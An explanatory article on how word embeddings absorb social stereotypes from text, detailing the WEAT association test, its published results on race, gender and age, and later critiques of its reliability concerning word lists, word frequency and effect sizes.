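# Bias in word embeddings and the limits of correcting it with added rules

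## How do word embeddings pick up bias from human text?

A word embedding is a table that gives each word a list of numbers, called a vector, which a computer program learns from the words that occur near it in text. Programs need such a table because they work by calculation, and a bare word offers nothing to calculate with. To a machine, "nurse" and "surgeon" are two different strings of letters. Once each has a vector, a program can work out that the two are related. By 2016 researchers had applied embeddings to tasks from web search to the reading of CVs, as Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) noted in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*

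Word embeddings are learned from text that people wrote, so they pick up the writers' habits of thought along with their vocabulary. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, *Science*, 2017) showed that a widely used embedding reproduces associations psychologists had already measured in people, some harmless and some ugly. This finding made it more pressing to decide whether engineers should clean up the vectors or leave them alone and add rules about what a program may do with them.

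### From neighbouring words to numbers

Linguists in the 1950s noticed that words with similar meanings tend to turn up in similar surroundings, an observation they called the distributional hypothesis. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, illustrate it with the word "ongchoi". Suppose a reader has never seen the word, but meets it sautéed with garlic, served over rice, and with its leaves in a salty sauce. Spinach and chard keep the same company, so the reader guesses that ongchoi is a leafy green. (It is; another English name is water spinach.)

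The simplest way to make a computer do this is to count. The program goes through a large body of text and, for each word, tallies which other words occur within a few places of it. Jurafsky and Martin give these counts from Wikipedia:

| Word | near "pie" | near "data" | near "computer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 442 | 8 | 2 |
| digital | 5 | 1,683 | 1,670 |
| information | 5 | 3,982 | 3,325 |

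Each row is already a vector. To compare two rows, researchers mostly use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| |w|)

The numerator is the dot product, which multiplies the matching entries and adds up the results. The denominator divides this by the lengths of the two vectors, because common words have large counts everywhere and would otherwise look similar to everything. The result is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It is 0.996 for "digital" and "information", and 0.018 for "cherry" and "information".

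A real table of counts has a column for every word in the vocabulary, and nearly all its entries are zero. Word2vec and GloVe, the two embedding methods most relevant here, produce much shorter vectors, commonly of 300 numbers. Only a word's position relative to other words is informative, and a person can't interpret any single number in its vector.

A team at Google built word2vec in 2013. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) proposed two designs, one that predicts a word from its neighbours and another, the skip-gram, that predicts the neighbours from the word. Later that year, *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013) introduced negative sampling, a way of training the skip-gram with less computation.

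Training starts from random vectors. When the program reaches a phrase such as "tablespoon of apricot jam", it takes "apricot" and "jam" as a true pair, then draws a few words at random, perhaps "matrix" and "Tolstoy", to make false pairs with "apricot". For each pair, it computes the dot product x of the two vectors and converts it to a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). It then adjusts the vectors so that the true pair would score a little higher and the false pairs a little lower, with bigger adjustments where the probability was further off. It repeats this for billions of words. The probabilities are used only to train the vectors, which the engineers keep when training ends.

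GloVe, which Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014) introduced in *GloVe*, does its counting first and fits the vectors to the counts afterwards. It normally looks ten words to each side, and a word d places away adds only 1/d to the tally. The method rests on an observation about ratios. In the text that Pennington and colleagues used, "solid" was 8.9 times as likely to occur near "ice" as near "steam", while for "gas" the ratio was 0.085. For "water" and "fashion" it was close to 1, so those words do little to tell ice from steam. To make differences between vectors follow such ratios, GloVe adjusts the numbers until, as nearly as possible,

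w · c + b + b′ = log X

where w is the vector of a word, c that of a neighbouring word, X the count for the pair, and b and b′ two adjustable constants, one for each word. Rare pairs get less weight in the fitting, since their counts are noisy. Caliskan and colleagues used a ready-made GloVe table of this kind, built from 840 billion words of web text, with 300 numbers for each of 2.2 million entries.

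Both methods determine a word's vector entirely from the words that appear near it. Intuitively, if "oculist" and "eye-doctor" both occur near "eye" and "examined", training moves their vectors close together, even if the two words never share a sentence. *word2vec Explained* gives much the same account but calls it "very hand-wavy". It also asks why the method produces good vectors and answers, "We don't really know" (*word2vec Explained*, 2014).

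Unexpectedly, the differences between vectors also capture relations between words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector whose nearest word, other than those three, is "queen". The difference between the vectors for a male word and its female counterpart is roughly the same throughout the table.

### How a stereotype gets in

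Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that the phrase "male nurse" is several times more frequent in text than "female nurse". Writers mention a nurse's sex when they think it will surprise the reader. Counting such phrases alone would suggest that nurses are male, more so than quarterbacks. Yet "nurse" lies closer to "female" than to "male" in the word2vec table that Bolukbasi and colleagues studied, which Google had trained on news articles.

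Word embeddings pick up bias because they learn a word's meaning indirectly, from the words around it. For "nurse", these include "she" and "her" a few words away, as well as other words that often appear near both nurses and women in print. An embedding can therefore associate nurses with women even if no journalist writes that nursing is women's work and no programmer enters it as a rule. The same procedure groups ongchoi with other vegetables, and nothing in the training formula distinguishes that fact about cooking from a stereotype about jobs.

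Word embeddings can amplify the bias in their source text. Compressing word co-occurrence counts into short vectors strengthens faint patterns, which is much of the reason embeddings work so well. Jurafsky and Martin report studies in which gendered words were more gendered in the embedding than in the statistics of the source text. The same vector arithmetic that completes "man is to king as woman is to" with "queen" also completes "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker".

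### Three meanings of "bias"

People who argue about biased embeddings often mean different things by "bias." In machine learning, it can mean any prior information that a system brings to a case, which Caliskan and colleagues call a prerequisite for intelligent action. One uncontroversial example is the view that flowers are more pleasant than insects.

A stereotyped bias is narrower. Caliskan and colleagues reserve the term for associations that come from aspects of human culture known to lead to harmful behaviour. Even an accurate association can qualify. Most nurses are women, but associating nurses with women is still a stereotyped bias if people who rely on that association tend to treat men and women unfairly. Statisticians use "bias" to mean a systematic departure from the truth, so they would call a table that correctly recorded the sex ratio of nurses unbiased.

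Caliskan and colleagues call acting on a stereotyped bias "prejudice". Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022) summarise the terms American law uses for unfair decisions in *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, published by the US standards institute NIST. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse than similar people because of a protected trait such as race or sex. Disparate impact means that a policy which looks neutral harms one group disproportionately. As a rule of thumb for hiring, federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the most successful group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. An employer who accepts 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women has a ratio of 0.7, which is below that threshold. Schwartz and colleagues warn that courts do not apply any one test uniformly.

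Any attempt at correction has to distinguish bias in an embedding from unfairness in a decision, because the embedding's stereotyped bias may never affect a decision, and decisions can be unfair for other reasons.

### Scores, thresholds and proxies

A classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, usually turns the vectors into a decision. For example, a classifier that screens job applications turns each application into numbers, perhaps by averaging the vectors of the words in it, and uses them to compute a score for how well the applicant seems to fit. It then compares the score with a threshold. If the score is 0.62 and the threshold is 0.60, the applicant gets an interview. If an engineer raises the threshold to 0.65, the same applicant is rejected, although the score and everything the classifier has learned are unchanged.

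A stereotype in the vectors causes harm through the scores computed from them. Bolukbasi and colleagues imagine someone searching for a computer science doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, whose directory then held 127 nearly identical student pages that differed only in the names. The embedding helps the search by linking "phd student" with "graduate research assistant". But it also places computing terms nearer to male names than to female ones, so a search engine using it would tend to rank John's page above Mary's. This is a thought experiment, not a measurement of a working search engine, but each step follows from the positions of the vectors.

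Deleting the names still leaves proxies, which are other features that allow a program to infer gender, race or another protected trait. In the news embedding, "receptionist" lies much closer to "softball" than to "football". By a measure that Bolukbasi and colleagues devised, gender accounts for 67 per cent of the link between "receptionist" and "softball". A screening program that was not given an applicant's name or sex could still respond to softball in a list of hobbies.

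Some links of this kind are legitimate. The same measure gave −1 per cent for "pitcher" and softball, as it should, since softball teams have pitchers. "Mathematician" and "geometry" both lean male in the embedding, but they belong together for reasons unrelated to gender. Most associations have both gendered and non-gendered causes, so a correction that removes every link correlated with gender will also remove some useful ones.

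### Fixed vectors and current language models

Word2vec and GloVe give each word one fixed vector, so the "bank" of a river and the "bank" that lends money share the same vector. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) uses this standard example to explain what changed afterwards. Current language models compute a new vector for a word each time it occurs, based on the words around it, but they still start from a table of fixed vectors. The models that *Context Staircase* (2026) analyses begin with one fixed vector for each token (a word or piece of a word), and later layers build on these vectors.

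Language models pick up stereotypes in much the same way. They learn by repeatedly predicting the next token in an enormous quantity of text. In the newer draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give the example of a sentence that begins "The professor said that" and continues with "he". A model trained on enough such sentences might learn to associate professors only with male pronouns. But the association is no longer stored in one row of a table where a researcher can look it up and edit it.

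Fixed embeddings are still used where computing power or training text is scarce, and where researchers want something they can inspect. In *A New Pair of GloVes*, Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025) retrained them on newer text, partly because the 2014 vectors had no entry for "covid". They tested the new vectors in a program that tags names in news stories from 2023. Its accuracy score rose from 82.1 to 84.6 out of 100 with vectors of 50 numbers, but only from 84.5 to 84.9 with vectors of 300. In one sentence, the program using the old vectors had labeled Bolsonaro, the former Brazilian president, as a place. Social scientists also train separate embeddings on text from successive decades to track how stereotypes have changed over a century.

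### Where a correction can go

Between the text and the decision there are four places to intervene:

1. Engineers can edit the training text before any learning takes place.
2. They can change the vectors, or a model's other internal representations, so that these carry less information about a group. Bolukbasi and colleagues did this by finding a "gender direction" in the table and removing it from words that ought to be neutral.
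3. They can leave everything the system has learned as it is and change the decision rule, for instance by moving a threshold or requiring similar selection rates across groups.
4. They can give a language model instructions, either in the prompt, the text that a user or developer supplies at the time of use, or through further training on examples of instructions and good responses.

An instruction in a prompt resembles a changed threshold in that it leaves the model's learned numbers alone. Further training alters them.

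Editing the text may remove less bias than expected, even though it addresses the source. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier observation that the king-and-queen pattern survives even when researchers remove from the text all the word pairs that make up the relation. The observation concerns analogies in general and was not designed to test stereotypes. But if gender relations in the vectors come from thousands of faint regularities in the surrounding words, deleting the openly sexist sentences will probably leave most of the pattern in place.

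## What did Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan measure, and what did they find?

To test whether word embeddings had picked up human prejudice, Caliskan and colleagues drew on the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which psychologists use to infer people's associations from how fast they sort words into paired categories. They designed a counterpart for word vectors and ran ten comparisons with it, eight of them modelled on published IATs. All ten came out as the human results had led them to expect, including those for insects and flowers and for the names of black and white Americans.

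### Sorting words against the clock

Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz (1998) introduced the IAT in *Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition*. A participant sits at a computer with one finger on a left-hand key and another on a right-hand key, and words appear on the screen one at a time. One version, about flowers and insects, has five steps:

1. Press left for flower names and right for insect names.
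2. Press left for pleasant words such as "happy" and right for unpleasant ones such as "rotten".
3. Do both tasks at once, so that flowers share a key with pleasant words and insects share one with unpleasant words.
4. Relearn the first task with the keys swapped: insects left, flowers right.
5. Do both tasks at once again. Insects now share a key with pleasant words.

Most people slow down at the last step. The 32 students in the original experiment took on average 167 milliseconds longer per word when insects shared a key with pleasant words than when flowers did. To guard against order effects, half the students did the easy pairing first and half did the hard one first. The order did matter. Over the whole experiment, which also covered musical instruments and weapons, the gap averaged 223 milliseconds for students who began with the easy pairing and 129 for the others.

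Greenwald and colleagues calculated an effect size by taking the logarithm of the response times and dividing the average gap by its standard deviation, which measures how much the gap varied from student to student. The effect size was 1.35 for flowers and insects and 1.66 for instruments and weapons. Psychologists conventionally call an effect size of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

The test was meant to detect attitudes that people would rather not report, unlike a preference for flowers. In another experiment, white students who described themselves as unprejudiced still sorted faster when white-sounding names shared a key with pleasant words than when black-sounding names did. Critics have since questioned the test's reliability. It appealed to Caliskan and colleagues because researchers had already used it to document many associations and had published their word lists.

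### From response times to angles

The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) replaces speed with cosine similarity. It needs two sets of target words, X and Y, of equal size (say, flowers and insects), and two sets of attribute words, A and B (pleasant and unpleasant words). The calculation begins with an association score for each target word w:

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

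If "tulip" has an average cosine similarity of 0.4 with the pleasant words and 0.1 with the unpleasant ones, its score is the difference, 0.3. A negative score would mean that "tulip" was closer, on average, to the unpleasant words.

The test statistic is the total score of one target set minus the total score of the other:

s(X, Y, A, B) = Σ s(x, A, B) − Σ s(y, A, B)

Suppose "tulip" and "rose" score 0.3 and 0.2, while "flea" and "wasp" score −0.2 and −0.3. The flower scores add up to 0.5 and the insect scores to −0.5, so the statistic is 1.0.

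With so few words, a difference like this could easily be an accident. To find out how easily, the researchers use a permutation test. They pool the target words, divide the pool into two equal sets in every possible way, and compute the statistic for each division. The p-value is the share of divisions that do at least as well as the real one:

p = Pr[s(Xᵢ, Yᵢ, A, B) ≥ s(X, Y, A, B)]

If flowers and insects did not differ, the real grouping would be no more likely than any other to rank near the top. There are six ways to split four words evenly between the two groups, and in the toy case their statistics are 1.0, 0.2, 0, 0, −0.2 and −1.0. Only the real grouping reaches 1.0, so p is one in six, or about 0.17. Researchers usually call a result significant only if p is below 0.05, which is impossible with four words because p can't be lower than one in six. The shortest target lists in the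 published study had six words each, which allows 924 divisions. Lists of 25 words each allow more than 100 trillion.

The effect size divides the gap between the two sets' mean scores by the standard deviation across all the target words:

d = [mean of s(x, A, B) over X − mean of s(y, A, B) over Y] / standard deviation of s(w, A, B) over X and Y together

In the toy example, the flowers average 0.25 and the insects −0.25, a gap of 0.5. Dividing that gap by the standard deviation of the four scores, about 0.255 (treating them as the whole population), gives an effect size of about 1.96.

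The effect size of 1.96 is close to the maximum of 2. The measure has this limit because a wide gap between the sets also widens the spread of the pooled scores. The IAT's effect size has no such limit. The measure also doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. If every score in the toy case were a tenth as large, the statistic would drop to 0.1, but the effect size would still be 1.96. A large effect size therefore means that the two sets separate cleanly, even if the gap between them is small.

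### The ten comparisons

Caliskan and colleagues ran the test on pretrained GloVe vectors, which were built from web text, and took their word lists from the psychological studies. They picked only IATs that studied attitudes across society at large and used words instead of pictures. Because other people had made the vectors and the word lists, they had little room to tune the outcome. They were also testing vectors that engineers were already putting into products.

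The team dropped some African-American names from the lists because they were too rare in the web text to have usable vectors. They also dropped an equal number of randomly chosen European-American names, leaving 32 names in each group. As a second check, they repeated everything with Google's word2vec vectors, which were built from news text.

In the results below, a positive number means that the first target set leans towards the first attribute set.

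| Target sets | Attribute sets | IAT effect size (participants) | WEAT effect size, GloVe | WEAT effect size, word2vec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers / insects | Pleasant / unpleasant | 1.35 (32) | 1.50 | 1.54 |
| Musical instruments / weapons | Pleasant / unpleasant | 1.66 (32) | 1.53 | 1.63 |
| European-American / African-American names | Pleasant / unpleasant | 1.17 (26) | 1.41 | 0.58 |
| The same, with names from a résumé experiment | Pleasant / unpleasant | none | 1.50 | 1.24 |
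| The same résumé names | Pleasant / unpleasant, shorter list | none | 1.28 | 0.72 |
| Male / female names | Career / family | 0.72 (39,000) | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Maths / arts | Male / female words | 0.82 (28,000) | 1.06 | 0.97 |
| Science / arts | Male / female words | 1.47 (91) | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| Mental / physical illness | Temporary / permanent | 1.01 (135) | 1.38 | 1.30 |
| Young / old people's names | Pleasant / unpleasant | 1.42 (43,000) | 1.21 | −0.08 |

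With GloVe, every result was statistically significant, the weakest being maths and arts, with a p-value of 0.018. Flowers and instruments served as a check on the method, since almost everyone prefers flowers to insects and instruments to weapons. GloVe reproduced those preferences from counts of neighbouring words alone.

News about crime and deprivation can't fully explain the result for African-American names. The longer list of unpleasant words includes "jail", "poverty" and "murder", so the result with that list may reflect such news more than dislike. But the shorter list contains words such as "nasty", "awful" and "failure", with nothing about prison or poverty, and the effect size was still 1.28.

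The comparison of illnesses is harder to interpret. The words used for mental illness are "sad", "hopeless", "gloomy", "tearful", "miserable" and "depressed", most of which describe moods that anyone might have. If an embedding places them nearer to "brief" than to "chronic", this may reflect how people write about moods and have little to do with psychiatric diagnoses.

Caliskan and colleagues warn against comparing the WEAT and IAT effect sizes in the table directly. The career figures, 1.81 for web text and 0.72 for the 39,000 people who took that IAT online, do not show that web text is more than twice as biased as those people. The subjects of an IAT are people, while those of WEAT are words, so the two standard deviations measure different kinds of variation. An embedding blends the writing of everyone whose text went into it. The researchers compare using it to measuring the average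 association of all those writers without being able to see how they differ from one another. People who write on the web are also not a representative sample of any population. The p-values have the same limitation. A tiny one means that the pattern holds consistently across many words, but it does not measure how many people share the association.

The news embedding gave a significant result in nine of the ten comparisons. The exception was the comparison of young and old people's names, where the effect vanished. Caliskan and colleagues attributed this to rare words. The news text was roughly a tenth the size of the web text, the test had only eight names on each side, and names like Mortimer and Ethel are uncommon in news stories. The gender results barely changed, but the effect for African-American names fell from 1.41 to 0.58. Rarity may also explain that drop, though journalists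 may write about people differently from people writing on the web.

### Names that cost applicants interviews

Two of the ten comparisons take their names from a field experiment, not an IAT. The economists Bertrand and Mullainathan reported the experiment in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). Between July 2001 and May 2002, they sent 4,870 invented résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. Most employers received four résumés, two stronger and two weaker. Within each pair, the economists randomly gave one résumé a distinctively white name, such as Emily Walsh, and the other a distinctively black name, such as Lakisha Washington.

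The economists took first names from Massachusetts birth records from 1974 to 1979, then asked people in public places in Chicago what race each one suggested. They discarded names that people did not associate with the race the records indicated. Jerome, for instance, was much more common among black babies, but many people did not think of it as a black name.

Employers called back 9.65 per cent of the applicants with white names and 6.45 per cent of those with black names, a ratio of 1.5. A white name raised an applicant's chance of a callback as much as about eight more years of experience would have. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate for white names from 8.5 to 10.8 per cent, but for black names only from 6.2 to 6.7 per cent. Most employers called nobody. Of the rest, 111 favoured the white applicants, 46 favoured the black applicants, and 63 treated them alike.

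Each employer saw four different résumés, although Caliskan and colleagues describe the résumés as identical. The comparison is fair because Bertrand and Mullainathan assigned the names at random. They acknowledge other limits: they counted interview invitations, not job offers or wages, and some employers may not have noticed what a name implied.

In the GloVe table, the white names from this experiment lie closer to the pleasant words than the black names do. Caliskan and colleagues take this as further evidence that implicit associations help to explain the gap in callbacks. The evidence is indirect because it comes from web text, and nobody measured what the employers in Boston and Chicago associated with the names.

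### Stereotypes and job statistics

Some associations in an embedding also match facts about the world. To measure how closely, Caliskan and colleagues devised a companion test, the Word Embedding Factual Association Test (WEFAT). It has one set of target words, such as occupations, and a known figure for each of them, such as the percentage of its workers who are women. Each occupation gets a score from its similarity to female words (A) and male words (B):

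s(w, A, B) = [mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B] / standard deviation of cos(w, x) over A and B together

Here the researchers calculate the standard deviation across the attribute words, so each occupation has its own normalised score. They then fit a straight line to see how well the scores predict the percentages.

They took employment figures for 2015 from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. The embedding has vectors only for single words, so they shortened longer job titles, such as "chemical engineer" to "engineer", and dropped those they could not shorten. For the remaining 50 occupations, the correlation between the score and women's share of the job was 0.90, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. They repeated the test with 50 names that Americans give to both boys and girls, such as Casey and Jordan. The correlation between the score and the share of women among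 people with each name was 0.84. It may have been lower because the most recent name figures they could find came from the 1990 census.

The embedding may be a less faithful record of who does which job than a correlation of 0.90 suggests. In *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017) found that women's share of a job accounted for 46 per cent of the variation in its gender bias, whereas a correlation of 0.90 corresponds to 81 per cent. They used the news embedding, a different list of occupations and a different measure, based on the distance between vectors. Jobs that employed men and women about equally showed no bias on average.

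Garg and colleagues also had ratings from crowd workers in the United States of how strongly people stereotype each occupation as male or female. These ratings accounted for 66 per cent of the variation in the vectors' gender bias, against 41 per cent for the employment figures on the same jobs. When both were included in one statistical model, the stereotype ratings still predicted the bias, but the employment figures added no detectable predictive power. The embedding apparently follows the job market because popular stereotypes do too, and where stereotypes differ from the employment figures, the vectors are closer to the stereotypes.

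### "He is a doctor. She is a nurse."

Turkish has a single pronoun, "o", for "he" and "she". At the time of the study, Google Translate turned "O bir doktor. O bir hemşire." into "He is a doctor. She is a nurse." Caliskan and colleagues saw the same behaviour with Finnish, Estonian, Hungarian and Persian, which also lack gendered pronouns.

In the 2016 preprint of their paper, Caliskan and colleagues report running all 50 occupation words from the employment test through the translator. It chose "he" for most of them and "she" for about a quarter, and the gender association of the word's vector predicted the choice almost perfectly. They did not look inside the translator, so the test can't establish that word vectors caused the choices. More likely, both systems had learned the same pattern from similar text. But the example does illustrate how a program that has to pick one English pronoun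 can print "he" every time, even though an occupation's vector may lean only slightly towards men.

The preprint's other example is sentiment analysis, in which a program rates text as positive or negative, for instance to gauge what customers think of a product. A very simple program might score each word by its closeness to pleasant and unpleasant words and add up the scores. In film reviews, it would on average score a sentence with a European-American name higher than the same sentence with an African-American name. Caliskan and colleagues call this program a straw man and did not test a real sentiment analysis product, but the result follows from the arithmetic for any program built this way.

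### Other centuries and other languages

Caliskan and colleagues suggested that WEAT might reveal the associations of people whom psychologists cannot test, including the dead. Garg and colleagues came close to trying this. They trained separate embeddings for each decade of the twentieth century on American books and other texts, and compared them with census records. In every decade from 1910 to 1990, occupations with more women were closer to words for women. The occupation vectors were closer overall to words for men throughout, but the gap shrank from the 1950s to the 1990s as women entered more of these jobs.

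Census records don't cover character traits, so Garg and colleagues checked the embeddings' associations between gender and character against surveys from 1977 and 1990. People in those surveys had rated 230 adjectives as typical of men or of women. The ratings matched the embeddings of the corresponding decades well beyond chance. In the 1910 embeddings, the three adjectives most closely associated with women were "charming", "placid" and "delicate". In the 1990 embeddings, "maternal" ranked first, and "caring" and "emotional" were also in the top ten.

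In *Historical representations of social groups across 200 years of word embeddings*, Charlesworth, Caliskan and Banaji (2022) used 850 billion words from English-language books published between 1800 and 1999. They traced both change and stability in the words that writers linked to 14 groups, including the Irish, the old and the rich.

Work on other languages supports the finding about gender but makes the published effect sizes look unusually large. Napp (2023, *Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language*) translated the word lists for career and family, maths and liberal arts, and science and arts, and applied them to embeddings from more than 70 languages. Most of the languages showed the familiar stereotypes, but on Wikipedia text the average effect size ranged from 0.35 for careers to 0.57 for maths, compared with the published 1.81 and 1.06 for English web text. In some languages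 the association was reversed.

The stereotypes were stronger in the languages of richer and more individualistic countries. In American web text, "career" and "salary" are clearly nearer to male words, and "wedding" and "children" nearer to female ones. In Bengali text from Bangladesh, the same lists are roughly balanced. Napp considers several explanations and urges caution about all of them. Noise may also play a part, since many of the languages studied have far less text online than English, and rare words had already weakened some of Caliskan and colleagues' results.

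School materials show a similar pattern. *Sexist textbooks*, an analysis of 1,255 books from 34 countries, found that female words were closer to words about home and appearance, while male words were closer to words about work and achievement. The words that leaned most male were "leader", "authority" and "powerful".

None of these studies establishes whether people learn their prejudices from language. Caliskan and colleagues had proposed this as a starting assumption, arguing that before anyone devises a complex account of how prejudice passes between generations, they should check whether learning the language would be enough. *Gender stereotypes are reflected in the distributional structure of 25 languages* (Lewis and Lupyan, 2020) compared embeddings with IAT results from 657,335 people in 39 countries. Where the main language linked men more strongly with careers and women with families,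 people tended to make the same link more strongly in the IAT, with a correlation of about 0.5. The language measure did not correlate reliably with what people said when asked directly about men, women and careers.

They then ran a preregistered test covering 31 IATs in British and American English. Associations that were stronger in one country's text also tended to be stronger among that country's participants.

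These correlations would appear whether language taught people stereotypes, people wrote down stereotypes they already held, or something else in the culture shaped both. To help tell these explanations apart, Lewis and Lupyan examined features of language that change slowly. Languages with more gendered job titles, like "waiter" and "waitress", had stronger career stereotypes in their text and in their speakers' IAT results. This is some evidence against the view that language merely reflects current attitudes, although job titles have a cultural history too. In an account published by Carnegie Mellon University, Lupyan argues that the link between text and speakers suggests a causal influence because it persists after controlling for various factors. Lewis stresses that the question still needs experiments and studies that follow people over time.

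## How far can the association test be trusted?

WEAT caught on quickly, and *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (2025) calls it arguably the most popular benchmark for bias in word embeddings. Its critics mostly accept that embeddings contain stereotypes, but they object that a WEAT score also depends on things unrelated to stereotypes, such as which words the researcher put on the lists and how common those words are.

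### The choice of words

Every WEAT result depends on word lists that somebody wrote. In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 word lists from 18 highly cited papers on measuring bias. Seven of the papers reused lists from earlier bias research, and many gave no reason for choosing particular words. Some lists already contained the stereotype in question. One for domestic work included "mom", and one for ugliness included "fat" and "wrinkled". A list of black American surnames and a list of white American surnames both included "Harris" and "Robinson".

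To test how much the choice of word list matters, Antoniak and Mimno imagined a scholar who wants to know whether book reviewers portray women more negatively in one genre than in another. They trained embeddings on Goodreads reviews and measured how close several published lists of female words were to the unpleasant words from the 2017 study. The results were similar across lists for romance novels but varied widely for history and biography, so the scholar might find a clear difference between the genres or none, depending on the list. Some of this variation is unsurprising, since one list began "woman, girl, she" and another "baker, counselor, nanny".

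Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, went further and picked words to produce the result they wanted. "Door" came out as more male than "curtain" when the attribute words were "masculine" and "feminine", but more female when they were "man" and "woman". The effect size was 2, the maximum, both times, even though the gap between the two words' scores was only 0.021 in the first case. The effect size is this gap divided by the standard deviation of the scores. With only two scores, the standard deviation is always half the gap, so the effect size is always 2.

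The example is weaker evidence against the test than it looks. Ethayarajh and colleagues describe these results as highly significant, with a p-value of 0.0, but there are only two ways to divide two words between two sets. The real division should count as one of them, which makes 0.5 the lowest possible p-value. The 2017 comparisons had between 6 and 32 target words on each side, and lists of that length would be much harder to skew by accident.

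Another reply is to let a program choose the attribute words. The algorithm in *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) takes an embedding and a list of names or other target words, searches for associations, and limits the share of reported associations that are false discoveries. It still linked names to words in ways that crowd workers rated as offensive. Somebody has to supply the target words, but a researcher's choice of "jail" or "poverty" as unpleasant words can't explain this result.

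### Common words and rare names

Word frequency is a more serious problem. Cosine similarity divides the dot product of two word vectors by their lengths, which depend on how common the words are. Suppose a neutral word has a vector of length 1 and a dot product of 2 with both "he" and "she". If the vectors for "he" and "she" have lengths of 5 and 4, the cosines are 0.4 and 0.5, and the neutral word seems to lean female. Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that, under idealised conditions, such a word gets equal scores only if the two attribute words are equally common, but in the English Wikipedia "he" occurs 11.8 million times and "she" 3.5 million.

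Those counts come from Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*. To isolate the effect of word frequency, they put all the words of Wikipedia in random order, so that each kept its frequency but lost its usual neighbours. This removed any stereotypes from the text, yet common words still leaned male in embeddings trained on it with either word2vec or GloVe. With GloVe, rare words also leaned female.

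In a related experiment from *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (2022), Valentini, Sosa and colleagues deleted random sentences containing "he" until the word was rare. With GloVe, "war" and "battle" could then score as more female than "hostess", and "lioness" as more male than "wrestler". The link between frequency and similarity persisted in all 78 combinations of training settings they tried.

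One alternative is to go back to the counts. For a word x, female words A and male words B, Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues also computed

bias = log [P(x | A) / P(x | B)]

which compares how often x occurs near female words with how often it occurs near male ones, allowing for how common each set is. On the scrambled text this score showed a slight male lean at all frequencies but no clear trend. The drawback is that it counts only direct neighbours, so it misses much of what embeddings learn from words that share similar surroundings.

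These experiments scored words one at a time, whereas WEAT compares two sets of targets. If frequency shifts the scores of both sets by the same amount, the shift cancels out. It won't if the words in one set are much rarer, which is a risk with names. *Unmasking the Mask* (2021) reports 491,860 occurrences of "James" and 6,292 of "Jamal" in Wikipedia and a large collection of books.

van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, found out how misleading this can be. They took 1.12 billion tweets from 214 metropolitan areas in the United States, adapted an embedding to each area's tweets, and ran WEAT with the 2017 names. Areas with higher anti-black WEAT scores also had higher anti-black IAT scores, with a correlation of 0.23. Controlling for poverty, education, population and other local characteristics barely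 changed it. But when the researchers controlled for how often black names appeared relative to white ones, the association fell to 0.06, which was not statistically significant. There had been a warning sign: areas with higher WEAT scores showed less racial resentment in surveys.

Their explanation is that people use positive words more often than negative ones, while embeddings tend to place common words near common words and rare words near rare ones. A rare name therefore ends up closer to the unpleasant words, whatever people write about those who have it. Black names are rare on Twitter in places where few black people live, so the WEAT score is higher there. They also cite work by Robert Wolfe and Caliskan herself, in which WEAT scores for minority names correlated strongly with the names' frequency.

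Race may still have an effect of its own. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tries to separate it from other influences in current systems by estimating the effects of several features at once. The models had to choose between two names. The order of the names mattered most, followed by gender, age and popularity, with race last, but the models still generally favoured whiter names. Because the study concerns choices made in response to prompts, it can't establish how much of a WEAT score comes from frequency.

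### Large effect sizes from small differences

In *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation*, Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2023) constructed a case with no bias. They drew similarities between 16 imaginary target words and 16 imaginary attribute words at random from a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.08, about what they had observed among neutral words. One sample, which they chose because it was unusual, had an effect size of 1.27, as large as several of the 2017 results.

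The association test can report a large effect size for a small difference because it averages similarities before measuring their spread. Each target word's score is the difference between two averages of eight similarities, so the standard deviation falls from 0.08 for individual similarities to about 0.04 for the scores. The effect size divides by this smaller number, so a gap of only 0.05 between the groups gives an effect size above 1. When Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak analysed the individual similarities, the groups differed by between 0.005 and 0.061 on one attribute list (a 95 per cent confidence interval). On the other list, they couldn't rule out a difference of zero.

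They also report that about 38 per cent of 10,000 bias-free simulations gave an effect at least as extreme. That doesn't fit the set-up they describe. With eight words in each group, chance differences between the group averages have a standard deviation half that of the scores, so an effect of 1.27 in either direction should turn up roughly once in a hundred trials. The permutation test guards against such chance results, as long as nobody runs many comparisons and publishes the best one. But it reshuffles only the target words, so even a tiny p-value doesn't show whether a different list of pleasant and unpleasant words would have given the same answer.

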